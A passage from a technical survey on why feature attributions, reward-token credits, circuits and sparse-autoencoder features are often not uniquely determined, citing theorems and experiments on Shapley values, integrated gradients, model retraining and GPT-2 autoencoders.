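- Dummy: a feature that never changes *v* gets nothing.
- Symmetry: features that play interchangeable roles in *v* get equal shares.
- Linearity: if *v* is a weighted sum of two functions, the shares are the same weighted sum of the shares for each.

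The proof uses the fact that any *v* that is zero when no features are present is a weighted sum of AND functions, each equal to 1 when every feature in a particular set is present and 0 otherwise. For one AND function, the dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside the set, and symmetry and completeness divide the credit equally among those inside. By linearity, a feature's credit for *v* is the same weighted sum of its credits for the AND functions. The search by two redundant workers, for example, is A + B − (A AND B), so each worker gets 1 − ½ = ½.

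The axioms determine the shares once someone has chosen *v*, but they don't determine *v*. The model and the input (1, 1) stay the same in every row of this table:

| Baseline | Total to divide | Share of *x*₁ | Share of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the baseline (1, 0), *x*₁ already has its actual value, so only *x*₂ can account for the change. A common baseline sets every feature to zero, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Setting every feature to its average avoids this, but then a feature whose actual value is average gets no credit, however heavily the model relies on it.

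The shares also depend on which output the auditor divides. Suppose the loan model starts at log-odds of −2.5, a high income adds 3, a steady job adds 2, and the bank approves anyone above zero. If the auditor divides the log-odds, income gets 3 and the job gets 2. If the auditor divides the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, income gets 1 and the job gets 0, because a high income alone is enough for approval and a steady job alone isn't. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) found that switching between probabilities, log-odds and decisions can change the sign of a share and which feature ranks first.

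### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves all the features from the baseline to their actual values at the same time, along a straight line. It adds up how much each feature contributes to the change in output along the way:

φᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

The method needs a model with gradients, so it works for neural networks but not for collections of decision trees. The product *x*₁*x*₂ equals AND when each input is 0 or 1. At the point (α, α), its slope with respect to each input is α. Integrating α from 0 to 1 gives each input a share of ½, which matches its Shapley value.

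But *x*₁*x*₂² also equals AND when each input is 0 or 1, and integrated gradients gives its inputs shares of ⅓ and ⅔. The Shapley values are still ½ and ½, since they use only the outputs for the four combinations of 0 and 1. Integrated gradients also depends on the model's outputs for inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which may never occur in practice.

Switching one feature at a time also traces a path from the baseline to the input, along the edges of the square instead of its diagonal. The Shapley value averages over these edge paths. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss further axioms that can help choose between the two methods. One axiom, proportionality, requires the shares to be proportional to the features' values if the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (2, 1), the total is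 27. Integrated gradients divides it proportionally into 18 and 9, but the Shapley values are 17 and 10.

### Features that are missing

An analyst can use a population of other inputs instead of one baseline. *Marginal* treatment fills in the missing features with values from randomly chosen members of the population, regardless of the known features. *Conditional* treatment averages the model's output over only the members that share the known features.

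Suppose a loan model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and ignores the postcode. Half the applicants have high incomes, and they all live in one postcode where nobody else lives. For a high-income applicant, the two treatments give

| Known features | Marginal output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
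| **Share of income** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Share of postcode** | **0** | **0.25** |

Under conditional treatment, the postcode gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to *v*, and knowing the postcode changes *v*. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The other seven also got nonzero conditional shares.

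Conditional shares also depend on the precision of the recorded data. If each of the applicant's values is unique in the dataset, knowing any one of them leaves only that applicant to average over. The first feature in every order then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders makes all the shares equal, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data can cause this. Smoothing the data helps, but different amounts of smoothing produce different shares.

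Marginal treatment also has a drawback, because it runs the model on combinations of features that no applicant has, such as a high income with the other postcode. Training did not cover these combinations, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two treatments agree only when the features are independent of one another.

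Marginal treatment suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the postcode, while conditional treatment suits one who wants to know how much the postcode alone would tell an outsider about the decision. The widely used tool SHAP has caused confusion here because its original definition was conditional but its most common implementation is marginal.

### Why shares are a poor guide to what a change would do

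A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. That is a question about a contrast, but people often answer it with a share, reading a positive share for income as a sign that more income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such inferences can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem has four conditions:

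- The method is complete. The baseline may be a population, in which case the shares sum to *f*(*x*) minus the population's average output.
- The method is linear, in a slightly different sense from the axiom above. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range around *x* that the question is about.
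- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour inside that range, combined with piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large neural networks usually satisfy this.

Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP meet the first two conditions, apart from some technical requirements on smoothness. The reason for the result is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then forces its share to be *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), which contains no information about the slope at *x*. In these four models, the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0:

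| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Falling | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising from a lower start | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

A higher income helps in the first model, hurts in the second and makes no difference in the third, but the share is 0 in all three. The first and last models behave identically near the applicant, yet their shares differ.

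Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test. An analyst sees only the shares and has to decide whether the model is rising or falling near *x*. Suppose the analyst answers "falling" with probability *h* on seeing a share of 0. The answer is then correct with probability *h* for the falling model and 1 − *h* for the rising one. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all falling models, and *specificity* is the lowest over all rising ones, so

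specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model meets the bound exactly, with 0.5 for each. Because of linearity, the same construction works on each feature separately when there are several, so the bound holds for any pair of local behaviours the analyst wants to tell apart.

This worst-case result doesn't imply that attributions mislead half the time on the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages. In one simple family, the model is *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *n* at least 2, *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution, and *x* = 1. For a baseline with mean zero and an average *x*ⁿ between ½ and 1, the share is positive only if *a* exceeds a threshold greater than 2. The slope is positive when *a* exceeds 1/*n*, which is at most ½. The share therefore has the wrong sign whenever *a* is between ½ and 2, which happens 29% of the time.

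They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and computed attributions for 20 test examples from each. They used the attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network again. They repeated the tests with 40 different cut-offs for what counts as a large share.

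SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, all five methods performed close to random guessing. The image results are less informative because the questions were about single pixels, while SHAP estimated its shares by hiding whole groups of pixels.

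The gradient does better on local questions because it measures the slope at *x* itself, so it is reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose an output can't change faster than its input, and an auditor wants to know whether moving ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 random runs, the auditor will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never get a false positive. For one feature, fewer than a dozen runs are enough. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

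### Shares as a summary

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this. Sarpong and Commey write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the baseline, the treatment of missing features and similar choices. On this view, two analysts who get different shares from different baselines need not disagree about the model, because they have asked different questions. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to ordinary statistics. An average income is useful even though many different populations have the same average.

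This is a reasonable defence of the auditor's original question. With the average application as a declared baseline, "income accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3" accurately describes a particular calculation. But under this defence, attribution loses the uses that made it attractive. A share no longer shows what the applicant should change, and a zero share no longer shows that the model ignores a feature. A ranking of features also depends on more than the model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

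Some critics think declaring a baseline isn't enough. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) argues that Shapley values in this role provably lack rigour and can mislead people in high-stakes decisions, and favours symbolic methods. Even a full declaration covers only one trained model, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that the top-ranked feature is often unstable when features are correlated.

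### Dividing a reward model's score among tokens

A reward model also has many inputs and one output, so developers can use attribution to turn its score for a response into a reward for each token. Three methods do this in different ways.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit, which divides the reward model's score among the response's tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the model's last layer. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway. But attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the total score.

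Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model's scoring layer at every token and credit each token with the change:

*r*ₜ = *R*(prompt, tokens up to *t*) − *R*(prompt, tokens up to *t* − 1)

The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, leaving the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, so the prompt is the baseline. The calculation uses only the order in which the response was written, whereas the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

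In *SCAR* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value itself. They score versions of the response with some parts (tokens, phrases or sentences) missing and give each part its average contribution to the score. With 20 parts, the exact calculation would need about a million scores, so they use an approximation in which the number of scores grows with the square of the number of parts. They replace the missing parts with blank spaces and set the score of an empty response to 0. They say the policy would ideally write new text to fill the gaps, but this would take much more computation.

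A two-word response shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose a reward model scores "not" at 0, "bad" at −1 and "not bad" at 1, and nothing at all at 0. If the attention weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the credits for "not bad" are

| Division | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Prefix differences | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 |

Prefix differences credit "bad" because the score rose when it appeared. The Shapley value also includes the opposite order, in which "bad" lowers the score by 1 and "not" then raises it by 2. Running the reward model more times could not show which row is right.

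The last two methods also rely on scores for incomplete text. Developers normally train reward models on complete responses, so these scores may be as arbitrary as a loan model's output for an impossible applicant. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit checkers that evaluate only a final answer, as in mathematics. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) applies the Shapley value to larger parts, dividing the reward among several candidates that the model proposes at once. Because the candidates form an unordered set, the set still makes sense when one is removed, which may not be true of a sentence missing a word.

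### Gains in training

All three methods improved training in their developers' own experiments. The table shows average reward-model scores, which are comparable only within a row. A dash means the experiment did not include that comparison.

| Experiment | Whole score on last token | Even split | Attention | Other division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, attention study | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | – |
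| Question answering, RED study | 1.46 | – | −0.43 | 3.48 (prefix differences) |
| Summaries, SCAR study | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 (Shapley value) |
| Dialogue, SHAP and LIME study | 5.94 | – | 6.24 | 5.91 (SHAP) |

The first row shows averages over training, and the others show results on test prompts after training. The question-answering figures are for the oldest of three language models. On the newest, prefix differences raised the score only from 4.16 to 4.50.

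Language models acting as judges also preferred responses from attention-based training to those from standard training 69% of the time. For SCAR, the figures were 61% for summaries and 56% for dialogue. But higher reward scores didn't always lead judges to prefer the responses more often. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 to write summaries, prefix differences raised the reward score from 1.88 to 1.99, while the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model's fell from 79.0% to 78.5%.

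The last row comes from *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They passed SHAP scores through a softmax, a function that makes every share positive, so a word that lowered the score could no longer get negative credit for a good response. In their dialogue experiment, SHAP produced a lower reward than attention but won 54.0% of comparisons against the starting model, while attention won 51.4%. On a second dataset, SHAP produced the higher reward but won fewer comparisons. They got their best dialogue score, 6.58, by using an optimiser to choose the mix of SHAP, LIME and the original reward. The optimiser selected mixtures by the trained model's score, which doesn't measure whether the token credits were accurate.

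### Why useful shares need not be true ones

An even split contains no information about which tokens mattered, but in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiment it still produced a gain of 0.66 points, compared with 0.77 for attention. They found that spreading the reward out made it much easier for the critic to predict returns, which makes updates less noisy. In Cao and colleagues' dialogue experiment, however, an even split lowered the score from 6.93 to 6.17.

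Li and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate credit by adding random noise to every token's reward except the last, then adjusting the last one to keep the total the same. Even when the noise varied as much as the token rewards themselves, training worked better than when the last token received the whole score. This is evidence of robustness, as they say, but it also means that we can't tell from a training gain whether the shares were accurate or badly corrupted.

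Prefix differences are a form of potential shaping, so they can change the sampling noise in the policy gradient but not its expected value. Chan et al. and Cao et al. also use potential shaping to show that their methods preserve the best policy. That conclusion follows as long as the shares of each response's reward add up to the original total. However, attention and Shapley shares depend on the complete response, while a shaping potential can depend only on the prefix, and this difference can affect learning.

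Suppose the reward model in the two-word example also scores "good" at 1 and "not good" at −1. In "not good", the Shapley value gives "not" a credit of −1 and "good" a credit of 0. In "not bad", "bad" also gets 0. A model that has written "not" therefore gets the same reward for either next word, although one response scores 1 and the other −1. If training credits each word only with its own and later rewards, it does not favor "bad" over "good". Prefix differences would give "bad" 1 and "good" −1. Cao and colleagues' formula allows part of the score to stay on the last token, which would restore some of this difference.

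The reward model's score also imperfectly reflects the judgements it learned from. If the model has learned to score confident wording higher, an exact division of its score will credit the confident words, even if the people who compared the responses cared only about the facts.

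## Different models and circuits that fit the same behaviour

The loan auditor treated the model as fixed. If the bank retrained it on the same records, the new model might be just as accurate but rank the features differently.

Suppose the model uses two standardised measures of income with a correlation of 0.98, and the best possible score is their sum, *x*₁ + *x*₂. One training run ends with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and another with 0.8 and 1.2. Each model misses the best score by 0.2 times the difference between the two measures, so its mean squared error is 0.04 × 2(1 − 0.98) = 0.0016, only 0.04% of the best score's variance of 3.96. The two models are equally accurate, but one relies more on *x*₁ and the other on *x*₂. Exact Shapley values would be correct for each model and would rank the two measures in opposite orders.

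### No ranking suits every model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, turns this into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by overall importance, for example the average size of a feature's Shapley value over many inputs. Such a ranking might have three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature *j* more importance than feature *k*, the ranking puts *j* above *k*.
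- Stable: the ranking is the same whichever trained model someone examines.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, which concerns their sum.

The theorem assumes that for any two features *j* and *k* in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to *j* and another gives more to *k*. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say *j* above *k*. If the ranking is stable, it also puts *j* above *k* for the model that relies more on *k*. But then it isn't faithful to that model, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

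The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. One argument for the assumption is that if two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model leaves its expected error unchanged and exchanges their importances. If the random training procedure also treats them alike, each feature will be the more important one half the time, apart from ties, so any fixed ranking will be wrong for half of the models.

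Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The impossibility result assumes only that the two opposed models exist. The project contains 305 checked theorems and 16 axioms, and its numerical predictions for particular kinds of model depend on some of those axioms. Writing the proofs for Lean also exposed two contradictions in an earlier set of axioms. One axiom implied that every collection of models is balanced between correlated features, which is false for a collection of identical models.

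### Lopsided credit in boosted trees

One of the numerical predictions concerns boosted trees. Such a model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. When two features have correlation ρ, the feature that the first tree splits on also accounts for most of what the other could have explained. The axioms say that only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's signal remains, and that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. The ratio of the two importances is then

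1 / (1 − ρ²)

If two features have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, one gets 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times as many splits as the other. Out of 100 splits, one gets about 84 and the other about 16. Retraining may reverse which feature gets more.

At high correlations, the measured ratios were much smaller than the formula predicted. A single split separates high values from low ones but ignores differences within each half. For a normally distributed feature, it captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance. Caraker and colleagues therefore changed the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²) and found that α = 0.60 fitted trees with one split.

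| Correlation | Original formula | Corrected, α = 0.60 | Measured, one split | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the original formula's result is too high by a factor of nearly five. For trees of depth 3, the measured ratio stayed between 1.19 and 1.32 at every correlation tested. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, since any difference in importance creates an order that another model can reverse.

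### How often the order flips

Correlation between two features doesn't by itself make their importance ranking unstable. In a dataset of breast-cancer measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 boosted-tree models, close to the maximum of 50%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because their importances differ more. A dataset of 32,581 loans had three correlated pairs of features and no unstable pairs.

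How often retrained models reverse the importance order of two features depends on the average gap between the features relative to how much that gap varies. Let Δ be the average difference in importance across retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences are normally distributed, the fraction of models that reverse the average order is Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is 44% when Δ/σ is 0.15 and 2% when it is 2. Across six datasets, the formula matched the observed rates well when the ratio was above 0.5. Below 0.5, it predicted a rate of 40% on average, but the observed rate was 18%.

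Some of the flips came from the evaluation. When each breast-cancer model had its own split of the data into training and test sets, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning that they flipped more than 10% of the time. That number fell to 102 when all the models used the same split. When Caraker and colleagues also switched off random sampling during training, all the models were identical, but the flips returned when they trained the models on different random samples of 80% of the rows.

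They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had an absolute correlation above 0.5, and in 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair was unstable. The share with an unstable pair was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

The survey presents 68% as a conservative estimate because a sample of 20 models often fails to reveal an unstable pair. A pair whose true flip rate is exactly 10% has only a 32% chance of exceeding the threshold. But a dataset counts as unstable if even one of its pairs exceeds the threshold, which pushes the estimate up. A pair with a true rate of 5% exceeds it about 8% of the time, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would have roughly a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. This may explain part of the gap between small and large datasets.

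When models rank features in a different order, the stated reason for refusing an applicant can change. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models supplied it. Ranking words by attention also gave different results across five fine-tuning runs of a small language model, with "not" and "bad" in one order in three runs and in the opposite order in two.

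### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. DASH gives up completeness, because the averages of two interchangeable features approach each other and the analyst reports a tie instead of ranking them. In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so the analyst uses a statistical test to decide whether the gap is large enough to rank the pair.

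In simulated data with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. Averaging *M* models divides σ by √*M*, so bringing the flip rate down to 5% takes about

*M* = 2.71σ²/Δ²

models. For the perimeter and area measurements, where Δ/σ is about 0.15, this is 120 models. The observed flip rate for that pair was still 30% with 25 models. It was zero with 50, but only 50 models existed, so every average of 50 was probably the same average.

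A rejected applicant wants to know about the model that rejected them, but the averages describe the models that the bank might have trained. If the model that rejected them relied almost entirely on salary, giving salary and bonus equal credit is stable but doesn't describe the decision.

### Many circuits in one network

Even for a fixed model, there may be several accounts of how it works inside. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned, often by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria lead to a single answer, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

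Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They looked for such algorithms in two ways.

The researchers first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if an activation of 0.4 counts as "on", and AND if it counts as "off". Choices like this gave an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

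The other search started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, Méloux and colleagues copied activations from a different input into those neurons and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways. The test is demanding because it intervenes on the network instead of only observing it, yet it didn't single out one algorithm.

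Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs led to fewer circuits but more interpretations.

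Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Some of this variety probably comes from redundancy in the network rather than ambiguity in the evidence. In the archive example, a search for sufficient teams would return each worker alone, and both answers would be right. We can't tell from the number of sufficient circuits whether the intact network uses all of them or only some. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves many ways to interpret each neuron. A richer behaviour might rule out more interpretations, but the handwriting example shows that more than one can remain.

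### Useful without being unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict what the model will do or help someone control it. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions, and nobody needs to choose between them.

This is convincing when the intended use matches the test that the explanation passed. Any of the 85 circuits will predict the XOR network's output. But if an engineer tries to remove a dangerous ability by disabling one of 85 sufficient circuits, the others may preserve it, so the engineer needs to know about all of them.

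Preferring simpler, sparser explanations did not single out one candidate in these experiments either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can check whether a circuit-finding method gives consistent results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this check on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the parts of the model and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples.

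They measured consistency as the average fraction of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they disabled a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other tasks, and compared the losses in accuracy. They made both measurements for large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and for individual neurons, with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

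| Parts and scoring method | Median consistency | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same components appear in example after example, but with EAP-IG, disabling another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as disabling its own circuit. In one model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole blocks of neurons. These shared components may do general work that every task needs. Circuits made of individual neurons are much more specific to their task, but they leave out nearly all of the neurons that score highly on any one example.

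Different scoring methods can find different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. At the component level, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Whether a component counts as part of "the addition circuit" may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

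### Features that change with the random seed

One response is to look for better units than neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as sums of features. If *h* is the list of numbers that the model computes at some point, the autoencoder approximates it as

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*_F*d*_F

plus a constant. Each *d* is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any one time. In the earlier equation *y* = *Xw*, the analyst knew the table *X* and had to find *w*. Here the autoencoder has to find both the directions and the strengths.

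Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give a small example in which an autoencoder recovers the wrong feature strengths. Three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and true strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 + *t* and *t* would give the same activation for any *t*. The autoencoder they analyse returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it loses the third feature and ranks the second below the first, although the second is the strongest of the three and the first is the weakest.

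One check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two such autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% were shared for a model with 160 million parameters and an autoencoder with about 33,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B and 131,000 features. A smaller share of features tends to match in larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches of 91.8%, 87.0% and 54.5% for dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features.

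In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. How often features reappeared depended heavily on the type of autoencoder.

| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
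|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Here they reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders, but their features were less reproducible. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

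Individually, the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They are active less often, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the model's predictions. Together, though, they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the instability with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but learned features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. A point in a plane can be written as a sum of a few directions in many ways, so different runs can learn different directions. This shows one way that instability can arise, but not that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

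Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective. Some runs may therefore have stopped at worse solutions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the data leave the features undetermined. Runs may also agree on the wrong features. If two true features always occur together in the same proportion, one merged feature reconstructs them just as well with one active feature instead of two, so every run may learn the merged one. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone can't separate such features without further assumptions.

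A convincing description of a feature is even weaker evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

### When sparsity is enough

Sparsity can determine the feature strengths uniquely when the dictionary of directions is already known and at most *k* features are active at once. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the classical condition that the strengths are unique if the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, is greater than 2*k*. This follows from the same argument used to establish when a few rewarded steps are identifiable.

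Learning the dictionary as well requires more conditions. According to *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its features if it satisfies the spark condition and the strengths are varied enough. A related result for TopK autoencoders derives the spark condition from perfect reconstruction with exactly *k* active features. That result doesn't apply to the GPT-2 autoencoders above, because they left between 10% and 17% of the variance unexplained.

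Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder's best solution is unique and correct in an extreme case, where two features are almost never active at once, no two directions point even partly the same way, and the autoencoder has exactly as many features as there are to find. Features cannot cancel each other when only one is present. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. It requires nearly perpendicular directions and a limit on how many features each activation contains, and it identifies the smallest set of features that fits.

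These guarantees depend on assumptions about how the activations arose, which nobody can observe directly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) therefore studies what the best dictionary looks like when the data don't satisfy those assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that this dictionary contains the true features.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require only that independent runs give the same result. They prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough for this, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different active features. Two runs could then learn the same features but identify different ones as present in a given sentence.

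Their positive result assumes good reconstruction and dense sampling of the data. It also requires the directions to be nearly perpendicular, but only for combinations of features that actually occur. This is much easier to check than perpendicularity for every possible combination, and Nelson and colleagues found that their modified autoencoders approximately satisfied it. Finally, features must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. An experimenter can sometimes arrange this by choosing the text. For example, if a model's features for Paris and France nearly always occur together, prompts about Paris, Texas, could help separate them.

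## Dividing a team's reward among its agents

When several agents share one score, all of them contribute to every run, so their contributions can be as hard to separate as two features that always occur together. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of agents that received only a joint reward. When a single network controlled both agents, training could produce one active agent and one "lazy" one. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration mostly lowered the joint reward, which discouraged it from learning.

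Their alternative, VDN, gives each agent its own Q-function and assumes that the team's Q-function is the sum:

*Q*_tot = *Q*₁(*h*₁, *a*₁) + *Q*₂(*h*₂, *a*₂) + … + *Qₙ*(*hₙ*, *aₙ*)

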